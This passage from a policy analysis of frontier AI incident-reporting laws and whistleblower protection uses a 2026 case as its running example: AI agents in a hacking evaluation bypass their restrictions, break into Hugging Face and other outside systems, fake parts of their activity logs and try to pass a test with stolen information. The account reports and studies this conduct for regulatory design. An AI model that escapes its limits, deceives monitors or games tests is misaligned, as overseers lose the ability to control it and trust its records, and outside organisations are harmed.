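| The break-in begins | 9 days | 84 days |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents as responsible | Same day | At least 29 days |

If the deadline is counted from when the company works out what happened, OpenAI met even the White House's standard in the Hugging Face case, and would have met it however long it had taken to notice the attack. Such a deadline gives a company no reason to work faster and may give it a reason to delay its conclusion. The FDA's 15-day deadline for drug trials has the same flaw.

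The reporting period would be better started when anyone at the company first has good reason to suspect an incident. Starting it at the break-in would be too harsh, since nobody can report what they don't know. In the Hugging Face case, the first report would then have come in late May or on 27 June, before any attack on Hugging Face, and would have concerned agents evading their restrictions inside OpenAI. The obvious recipient would have been a regulator rather than Hugging Face, and the regulator could have asked why the run was still going.

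This standard makes the company responsible for what its junior staff know, which gives it a reason to train them to pass that knowledge on. But suspicions are far more common than incidents. OpenAI's agents complete enormous numbers of runs, and a duty to report every odd run within a day would overwhelm a regulator, as safety reports from drug trials have overwhelmed the FDA. The duty would have to be limited to a short list of events, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission.

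The risks of immediate disclosure also depend on who is told. OpenAI could have told Australia on 12 August that one of its agents had entered a government system and that details would follow. Telling the public that day might have helped an attacker use the same weakness before the government closed it. If "immediately" leaves no time to check the facts, first reports will be short and sometimes wrong, as OpenAI's was about the agents' aims. Such reports are tolerable as long as the company has to correct and complete them, but they would be less so if the first one triggered an automatic halt. A company would then have lawyers review every word, and the report would arrive later or contain less.

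### What companies tell their investors

Investors also have a claim to hear about incidents. Publicly traded American companies file regular reports with the SEC and must disclose information that would matter to a reasonable investor. Misleading statements can bring large penalties, such as Boeing's $200 million fine. These filings might therefore reveal incidents that a company has not announced elsewhere.

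Few AI incidents have appeared in companies' securities filings so far. A study of 307 incidents identified only four in such filings, or 1.3 percent. Companies did not necessarily hide the other 303, because most AI incidents are too small to affect a large company's finances, and a company without publicly traded securities usually has nothing to file. An accountant could reasonably leave out the Medicare break-in, which exposed some health statistics and led OpenAI to apologize.

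If a halt rule means that an incident can stop a company from selling its main product or training the next one, investors will want to know about incidents even when they did no damage. More incidents would then belong in the company's securities filings, where false statements carry heavier penalties than under most reporting laws. But the company's share price would probably fall on the news, as Boeing's did after the Lion Air crash, and executives who hold shares would then lose money from an honest report before any regulator had decided whether to order a halt.

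## Mandatory incident reporting laws for frontier AI

California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, state officials decided that the break-in did not qualify. New York and Illinois have passed laws that define such incidents the same way and take effect in January 2027. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

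### What the laws require

California's law is SB 53, New York's is the RAISE Act and Illinois's is SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that all three define a critical safety incident identically. As set out in Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the four categories are:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
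2. A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

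The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which it defines by outcome: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The table compares the terms. California's deadlines come from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*; New York's terms come from IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance; and Illinois's penalties and start date come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

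| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Deadline in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None in the Act |
| What starts the duty | A definite incident | Reasonable belief in one | Reasonable belief in one | Not specified |
| Contents of the report | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same | The same | Relevant facts and possible corrective measures |
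| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A state office | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

New York's governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline and its rule that only definite incidents need reporting. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators instead secured a 72-hour deadline that applies once developers "reasonably believe" an incident has occurred. If the alert that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June 2026 had been reportable, the 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. California's deadline would have fallen on 12 July,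 during the attack.

All three state laws require very little detail, so they do little to deter thin reports. A developer has to give a "short and plain statement" of what happened. In New York and Illinois, it may amend its report when it learns more but doesn't have to. OpenAI's first public post about Hugging Face, which left out the failed repair of 5 July, would have covered every item on the form. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

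The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, adds detail to the Act. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that signatories must consider near misses, which the Act never mentions, when they reassess their safety frameworks and identify risks. The code does not require them to report near misses to the AI Office. It also provides that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", much like the FDA's rule for drug companies.

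### The break-in under state law

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. That category has several elements.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they might only have been using every means available to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A month later, METR's investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log is a fairly clear case of deceiving whoever monitors it.

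The exemption covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. The break-in happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation that OpenAI designed to elicit hacking. OpenAI did not design it to see whether agents would fake logs or attack a real company, so this element is probably met too.

The hardest element to satisfy is a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Illinois text lists three ways a model might create such a risk, and the break-in fits two of them: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. Arnold and Llerena still considered the event too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. One could reasonably argue the opposite, because the statute concerns risk rather than damage already done, and hundreds of agents that can break into one company unaided might break into a hospital.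 The text gives no baseline for "increased" and no measure of "materially", so a developer could defend either conclusion.

California officials sided with the narrower reading. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so the state may have reached its view without the best evidence of deception. A report from OpenAI could have supplied that evidence, but the state can require a report only if the incident already qualifies.

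### The break-in under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident matters only if the Act applied to OpenAI's test, and Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably did not. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model internally. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of models already on the market.

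But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and according to MLex (2026), it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a test environment and affects real systems. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* also notes that one of the models the agents ran on, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a product available in Europe, and that OpenAI had reporting duties for it. This argument is sound but limited, because OpenAI later attributed most of the attack to a prototype it never meant to release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the duty to report depends on a released model having taken part, a company can avoid it by testing only unreleased models.

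Even if the Act applied, the break-in still had to count as serious. Nobody died, and there is no sign that critical infrastructure stopped working. The agents stole credentials and other data, which might count as serious harm to property. If the data included personal information, the theft might also have breached EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Both arguments are plausible, but a reluctant company could contest either one.

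OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. It was less forthcoming about an incident at RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had used in May. Independent security researchers revealed the incident in September and said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said the company had filed no formal report. This suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly.

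Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), a Commission spokesperson who was asked about the wiki confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from the company. Hennis took this to mean a report about the wiki, but Euractiv reported 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported that incident. The spokesperson may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

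Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 AI companies in late August. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had first handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

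In mid-October the AI Office was still gathering information. A formal request has an advantage over the reporting duty because, as Christoph notes, a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. But the AI Office can only ask about incidents it has heard of.

### How each qualifying word helps a developer

Lawmakers had good reason to qualify these definitions, if only to limit the number of reports, but each qualification also lets a developer say truthfully that some incidents don't have to be reported.

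| Words in the law | What a developer could truthfully say |
|---|---|
| "causing death or bodily injury" | The agent escaped, but it hurt nobody |
| "deceptive techniques" | The agent used every available means to finish its task |
| "designed to elicit this behavior" | We built the test to see whether the model could hack |
| "materially increased" | Earlier models could already do most of this |
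| "serious" | The agents used a public website for routine tasks |
| "reasonable belief" | Our staff have not finished investigating |

The effect is stronger when a developer has to report only if several conditions are all met. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks each of the three elements of the deception category is 80 percent likely to be met. If the elements are independent, the chance that all three are met is only about 51 percent. The company could then decide not to report without ignoring strong evidence, and would have a decent defense in court.

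The state laws also let developers dispute causation. New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm, but this need not delay a report, since the developer can make the argument afterwards. Illinois's law is more troublesome because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". A developer that blames a customer's software can therefore dispute the cause before reporting anything.

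OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, now wants the state to widen SB 53. It proposes covering anything a model does that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would improve the law by covering the break-ins at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare statistics service, and because of the word "could," no one would have to prove harm. But it would not cover the message board and the compromised server, warnings that might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because they were on OpenAI's own network rather than a third party's. The takeover of the German wiki might not count either, if the agents bypassed no controls and read nothing confidential.

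### Reports that arrive after the harm

A government will seldom learn much from a law that requires a report only after a death or a billion dollars of damage. Other people notice such events, so a developer gains little by hiding them even without a reporting law. The law does not require a report when an AI agent escapes its controls inside the company, although that is when the developer can most safely stay silent and a report would be most useful. Reports of harm can still provide new information, since police who investigate a death may not know that an AI model was involved.

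Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) identified the incentive to conceal, downplay or contest incidents that can trigger a halt as one of four design patterns that cause reporting systems to miss incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, they drew on rules from public health, finance and other fields to build a framework of eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. They then tested it on ten cases, varying the facts to see when the result changed. The framework escalated five, gave two a lower-level alert and discarded three.

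Gomez and colleagues object to harm-based triggers because the developer often cannot see the harm. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may learn of the theft within hours, but any injury will happen elsewhere and perhaps months later. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads. Gomez and colleagues recommend similar automatic reports when a model's weights leak, when it helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or when its developer loses control of it.

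A second weakness is that the laws assess each incident separately. At the peak of one episode, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour. Assessed separately, each image might rate as a moderate harm, even though millions of them are a severe one. EU financial firms must assess computer failures together when they share a cause. The same rule might have helped at OpenAI, where nobody connected the three warnings that came before the attack on Hugging Face.

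Some thresholds are also impractical. A developer can't easily search its logs for an "infringement of obligations" that protect fundamental rights. The American figures are clear, but so high that a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall far below them.

Some harms are continuous and have no specific date to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have to report one every week. Gomez and colleagues would instead set a tolerated level and require a report when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

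The study is limited because the researchers tested their own framework on ten cases they chose themselves. Their criticism of the laws therefore comes mostly from reading the laws. The framework also excluded an alleged plot to use ricin, which they had classed as a near miss, even though one of its criteria covers near misses. A law with a near-miss category may likewise fail to cover the near misses people worry about.

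### Near misses, preserved data and safe harbours

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organization GovAI in September 2026, proposes widening developers' reporting duties to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes specifying which data developers must preserve, requiring more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, and testing safe harbours in pilot programs.

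Covering internal models matters most in the EU, because of its exemption for testing. The state laws already cover models that a company uses only internally, but their thresholds are so high that this achieves little. The penalties for concealment would also need to change, because near misses are easy to hide. If a near miss has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, the earlier reporting condition requires the penalty for silence to be at least 19 times what the developer expects to lose by reporting. A state fine of $1 million is enough only if that expected loss is less than about $53,000. If a halt would cost $1 billion, the fine would be enough only if fewer than one near-miss report in 19,000 led to a halt.

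A fine for the near miss itself would discourage reporting. In this example, even a $100,000 fine would make it cheaper to stay silent. A fine would also give the developer a reason to monitor its agents less closely, since it can't report what it doesn't notice. A penalty for hiding a near miss wouldn't discourage reporting, but it could also discourage monitoring if the developer fears that its records will expose a mistake.

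The argument for fining near misses is that developers would take more care to avoid them, and that some result from recklessness. Aviation's reporting system deals with this by waiving penalties only for inadvertent violations that people report promptly. A law for AI could similarly waive the fine for a near miss that the developer reports promptly and fully, fine the developer for a reckless one that it hides, and increase the fine if it destroyed the evidence.

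Data preservation and agent attribution would probably deter concealment more than a modest fine, because they raise the chance of discovery. Hugging Face could see that AI agents had attacked it, but needed several days to find out whose they were. If every agent carried a reliable identifier, victims could identify the company behind an attack. If preserved logs and identifiers raised the chance of discovery from 5 to 50 percent, the penalty needed to deter concealment would fall from 19 times the cost of reporting to an amount equal to that cost. Preserved logs would also make disputes about the cause easier to settle, though a developer could still object to handing them over.

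Under the state laws, a safe harbour could save a developer at most a few million dollars in fines, far less than a halt would cost. A developer would care more about a promise that a near-miss report alone will not lead to a long halt. Regulators should be careful with that promise, because the alert of 27 June was a near miss, and stopping the tests then would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Briefly stopping only the affected test, until engineers have fixed the fault, would protect the public and cost the developer much less than a long halt.

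Running a pilot first is sensible, since nobody knows how AI companies would respond. To judge whether the pilot worked, an auditor could search a random sample of preserved logs for near misses and check how many the company had reported. As in aviation, the number of reports could not show this.

Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to make reporting less burdensome. For many events, a developer could send a simple notice first and the details once it has dealt with the problem, or submit periodic reports. A government could keep the reports confidential and combine them so that nobody can identify the company. They also warn that if a reporting duty applies only to the results of risk assessments, companies will do fewer assessments unless the law sets a minimum. New York and Illinois require large developers to send summaries of any assessment of internal risks, normally every three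 months.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures, including its September accord with six AI companies. Publishing a promise can help customers and journalists notice when a company breaks it, but adds no legal penalty for failing to report an incident.

### Who enforces the duties

In the three states, only the attorney general can seek penalties for a missing report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports could mean that nothing has met the threshold or that companies are ignoring the law, and the state has no easy way to tell which.

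The best-known alleged violation of SB 53 concerns its requirement that large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, not its incident reporting rules. OpenAI's framework, published in May 2026, commits it to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and rating it in one of three tiers for each. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges OpenAI broke the law at least three times by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6, the full model and GPT-6 Astra without these ratings.

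OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, remained the basis for managing serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. OpenAI published assessments of the models under the older policy. But according to the Midas Project, that policy includes no assessment of loss of control, so following it would not fulfill the promise in the newer document. On the published evidence, the Midas Project seems to have the better argument, though no court has ruled on it.

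At $1 million each, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. A company might also decide to promise less next time, since the Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI's framework was so specific. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims, but so far California has relied more on trust than on verification.

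The EU can impose much larger fines. In the earlier example of a $1 billion halt, the penalty for not reporting had to exceed $2 billion. A fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover reaches that amount for a company with a turnover of about $67 billion. The AI Office would still have to prove that the company owed it a report, and the company could dispute this with all the earlier arguments about testing and seriousness.

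### Should the same body receive reports and order halts?

A developer might report more freely to a body that cannot shut it down, just as pilots report their mistakes to NASA and not to the FAA. California already partly separates reporting from enforcement, because the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general enforces the law. If the legislature adopts the shutdown power that Governor Newsom recommended, it will have to decide who holds that power. In the EU, the AI Office receives reports and can also restrict or recall a model.

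The evidence for separating incident reporting from the power to order a halt is mixed. Gene therapy researchers reported adverse events to the FDA, which could stop their trials, but mostly failed to report them to the NIH, which could not. A clear duty to report and a regulator that researchers took seriously seem to have mattered more than the fear of a halt. OpenAI also notified the AI Office of the attack on Hugging Face despite the office's powers, though Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

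Separating the body that receives reports from the body that can order a halt also works only if the first withholds some of what it learns from the second. If it passes everything on, the developer's risk is the same as before, but withholding information may mean the halt comes too late or never. Arnold and Llerena worry about information being held by a state agency with limited authority, where society pays for the reports and gets little benefit.

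A reasonable compromise would be for the receiving body to pass on a report immediately if the danger is continuing, and otherwise to remove the company's name and share only the lessons. Developers would then have less to fear from reporting a near miss that was over. But it is hard to tell when a near miss is over. On 6 July 2026, for example, OpenAI could have reported in good faith that it had found a compromised server and rebuilt it. The receiving body would probably have treated the danger as past and shared only the lessons, but the agents attacked Hugging Face five days later.

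## Protection for employees who report incidents

When a developer decides that the law does not require it to report an incident, some of its employees usually know enough to disagree. In the earlier model, an employee raises p, the chance that a hidden incident comes out, only if they know about it, recognize that it matters and can accept the risks of speaking up.

Suppose n people know of an event, a fraction a of them see its significance, and each of those tells someone outside with probability s. If they decide independently, then

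p = 1 − (1 − as)ⁿ

Suppose twenty people see an incident, a quarter of them understand what they saw (a), and each of those has a 5 percent chance of speaking (s). Then p is about 22 percent. If better protection raises s to 20 percent, p rises to 64 percent, and the penalty needed to deter silence in the $1 billion example falls from about $1.75 billion to $280 million. Training staff to recognize incidents would help just as much, since a and s have the same effect in the formula. The OpenAI team that saw agents misusing the internet in May 2026 may have needed training more than protection.

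These figures are probably too high, because colleagues rarely decide independently. At 5 percent each, one of the 100 or more Cruise employees who knew about the dragging would almost certainly have told the DMV, but none did. (Some of those employees probably thought Cruise had already shown it the video.)

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Willison (2024) quotes Kelsey Piper's report for Vox, which revealed that the release banned former staff from ever criticizing the company and from acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign the release, or signed and then violated it, could lose equity that was probably worth millions.

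Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down within a week of the Vox report. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity units and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported that the company did not release those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticizing them.

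Altman's statement may well be true, but the clause could still deter employees from speaking, because they could not know that OpenAI would never use it. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

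### What the law protects

California's SB 53 addresses part of that complaint. It bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who makes certain disclosures, or from using a contract to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and an employee who wins a case can recover legal fees.

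Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees it protects, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the boundaries of that group unclear. Other employees can fall back on the state's general whistleblower law, but they must reasonably believe that something illegal has happened. Smith (2026), in *California Labor Code section 1102.5*, describes that law as reaching almost every employer in California.

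In the EU, the AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and respond within three months. If an employer treats someone worse after they report a breach, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The AI Office opened its own encrypted, anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, about eight months before this protection began. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool too, but European law would probably not help much if an American employer fired them for it.

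The United States has no federal equivalent. Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, but it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the act's best chance of a vote.

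| | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Nearly all employees | Conduct they reasonably believe is illegal | Government or a superior |
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or authorities, and in some cases the public |
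| Federal bill | Employees, plus contractors in the defense bill version | A "substantial and specific" danger, or a violation | Government or the company |

If an engineer who ran the tests at OpenAI in May 2026 and saw agents reach the internet had wanted to tell the state, running tests might not have made them a covered employee. The event was probably not illegal, and California later decided that even the attack on Hugging Face fell short of a critical safety incident. The EU exemption for internal testing would have caused a similar difficulty. Only the federal bill would clearly have helped, because it would require an employee to show a danger to the public, but not a possible catastrophe or a broken law.

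### Employees who spoke in 2025 and 2026

Many of the employees who went public with warnings did so as they left their companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that an economics researcher left OpenAI in 2025 alleging that it was silencing research, which the company denied. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with public warnings in February 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and posted a resignation letter that drew more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with getting three senators with opposing views on AI to back one bill, and the speaker of New York's city council invited Coxon to testify. But the letter warned about the technology in general, which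 doesn't require inside knowledge of an incident.

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by 20 House Democrats that cites The New York Times, and *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter. If the account is right, the warning stayed inside the company. OpenAI did not mention it in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Congress.

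News broke in early October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

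OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why the company fired them. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and violations of its rules on sensitive information, and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, while Wang was told it was access to an executive's email. Wang said the company had granted that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked.

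OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge whether the firings were justified. A company has to be able to fire people who mishandle secrets, and it can seldom describe those secrets in public. But colleagues see only that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs, two of them after investigating the company's worst incident. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. Even if OpenAI was right about all three, employees who can't tell the firings from retaliation will be more careful about what they say, so s falls.

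Better whistleblower laws might not have changed the outcome at OpenAI. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who said existing law protects Californians who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to private organizations or the press. Bullock added that it probably shouldn't protect the second group.

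### What rewards achieve

Protection at best leaves employees no worse off than before they reported, but some American laws also provide financial rewards. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. The SEC pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties when a tip leads to sanctions above $1 million.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17 percent of detections, auditors for 10 percent and the SEC for 7 percent. In healthcare, where the False Claims Act applies because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person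 said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result of speaking up.

The healthcare comparison suggests that money matters, but a false bill may also be easier for an ordinary employee to spot than false accounts. Later studies had better controls. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that the SEC's program newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies already exposed to similar state laws, and estimated that the program cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared federal courts that treated whistleblowers' claims more or less favorably. Where the expected reward was higher, employees brought more cases, and the government joined a larger share of them. That share should have fallen if money had mainly attracted weak cases.

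All of this concerns fraud, where an employee usually knows that the conduct is wrong. An AI incident may not involve a crime, and the person best placed to report it may be the one who caused it.

### Ranbaxy: a large reward after eight years

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, sold medicines in the United States based on test data it had partly invented. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a manager there, checked the company's records at his boss's request and found fabricated data for drugs sold in dozens of countries. His boss took the findings to members of the board, who did not act on them. Thakur resigned in 2005 and that August began writing to the FDA under a false name.

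| Date | Event | Time since first message |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Thakur contacts the FDA | |
| February 2006 | The FDA inspects a Ranbaxy factory | 6 months |
| April 2007 | Thakur sues under the False Claims Act | 1 year 8 months |
| September 2008 | The FDA blocks imports of 30 drugs from two factories | 3 years 1 month |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleads guilty, and the company agrees to pay $500 million | 7 years 9 months |

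Thakur received about $48.6 million, but the prospect of that award was a much weaker incentive to come forward in 2005. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, it was then worth about $23 million, and if Thakur had put the chance of winning at one in five, its expected value was under $5 million before legal fees. In the meantime, he had no job at Ranbaxy and had to stay anonymous.

Thakur's case is encouraging because one insider with documents got a large company punished when its own board would not act. But the process was far too slow to be a way of triggering a halt. The FDA took three years to block the imports, and three years after an AI incident the developer would have retired the model.

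### Shares, jobs and a halt

A report that halts a training run threatens everyone who works on it, including colleagues who did nothing wrong, whereas a fraud report mostly threatens the people who committed the fraud. American mine law addresses a small part of this problem by requiring operators to pay miners idled by a withdrawal order, in some cases for up to a week. Staff at an AI company could lose more than wages, because much of their wealth may be in its shares.

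An engineer might have $10 million in shares, $4 million of them unvested, at a company worth $500 billion. If a halt costs the company $1 billion and its value falls by the same amount, the engineer loses only $20,000. But investors may treat the halt as a sign of deeper trouble. Boeing's shares fell about 11 percent in two trading days in March 2019, as countries began grounding the 737 MAX after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Suppose a report leads to a halt half the time, a halt cuts the share price by 10 percent, and there is an even chance that the company fires the engineer, who then forfeits the unvested shares. By comparison, a senior colleague might have $100 million in shares, all vested.

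| Expected loss from reporting | Engineer | Senior colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share price | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Forfeited shares | $2 million | None |
| Total without protection | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Total with perfect protection | $0.5 million | $5 million |

Legal protection removes most of what the engineer would lose by reporting an incident, but none of what the senior colleague would lose, because that loss comes from a fall in the value of their shares. This limits the benefit of the protection, since senior staff are more likely to know everything that happened. They have less reason to stay silent if they expect the incident to become public anyway, because the shares will then fall whether or not they report it.

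An award could make up the difference, but SB 53 offers none. Even if it paid 30 percent of its maximum $1 million fine for a first violation, the engineer would get $300,000, which is less than the loss that remains under perfect protection. With a $2 billion fine, an award of 10 percent would be $200 million, and a one-in-eighty chance of receiving it would have an expected value of $2.5 million, equal to the engineer's full loss.

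Paying employees a share of the fine also works poorly for halts. A halt raises no money, and a near miss reported in time may lead to no fine, so the most useful report could earn nothing. An employee could even earn more by waiting until the incident grew worse. A public fund would avoid both problems by paying a fixed award based on how useful the report was. The fund would need to pay within months, but no reward program is known for paying that quickly.

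### False reports, secrets and candor

Critics of rewards worry that they attract too many bad tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Some AI employees might also report trivial incidents because they think the whole industry should stop, or report just before an expected dismissal to make it look like retaliation. The federal bill and SB 53 both require a reasonable belief, which excludes deliberate lies but rightly protects honest mistakes. An employee's motive matters little if the regulator can check the claim against the company's logs. But it would be dangerous to let a tip trigger a halt before anyone had checked it.

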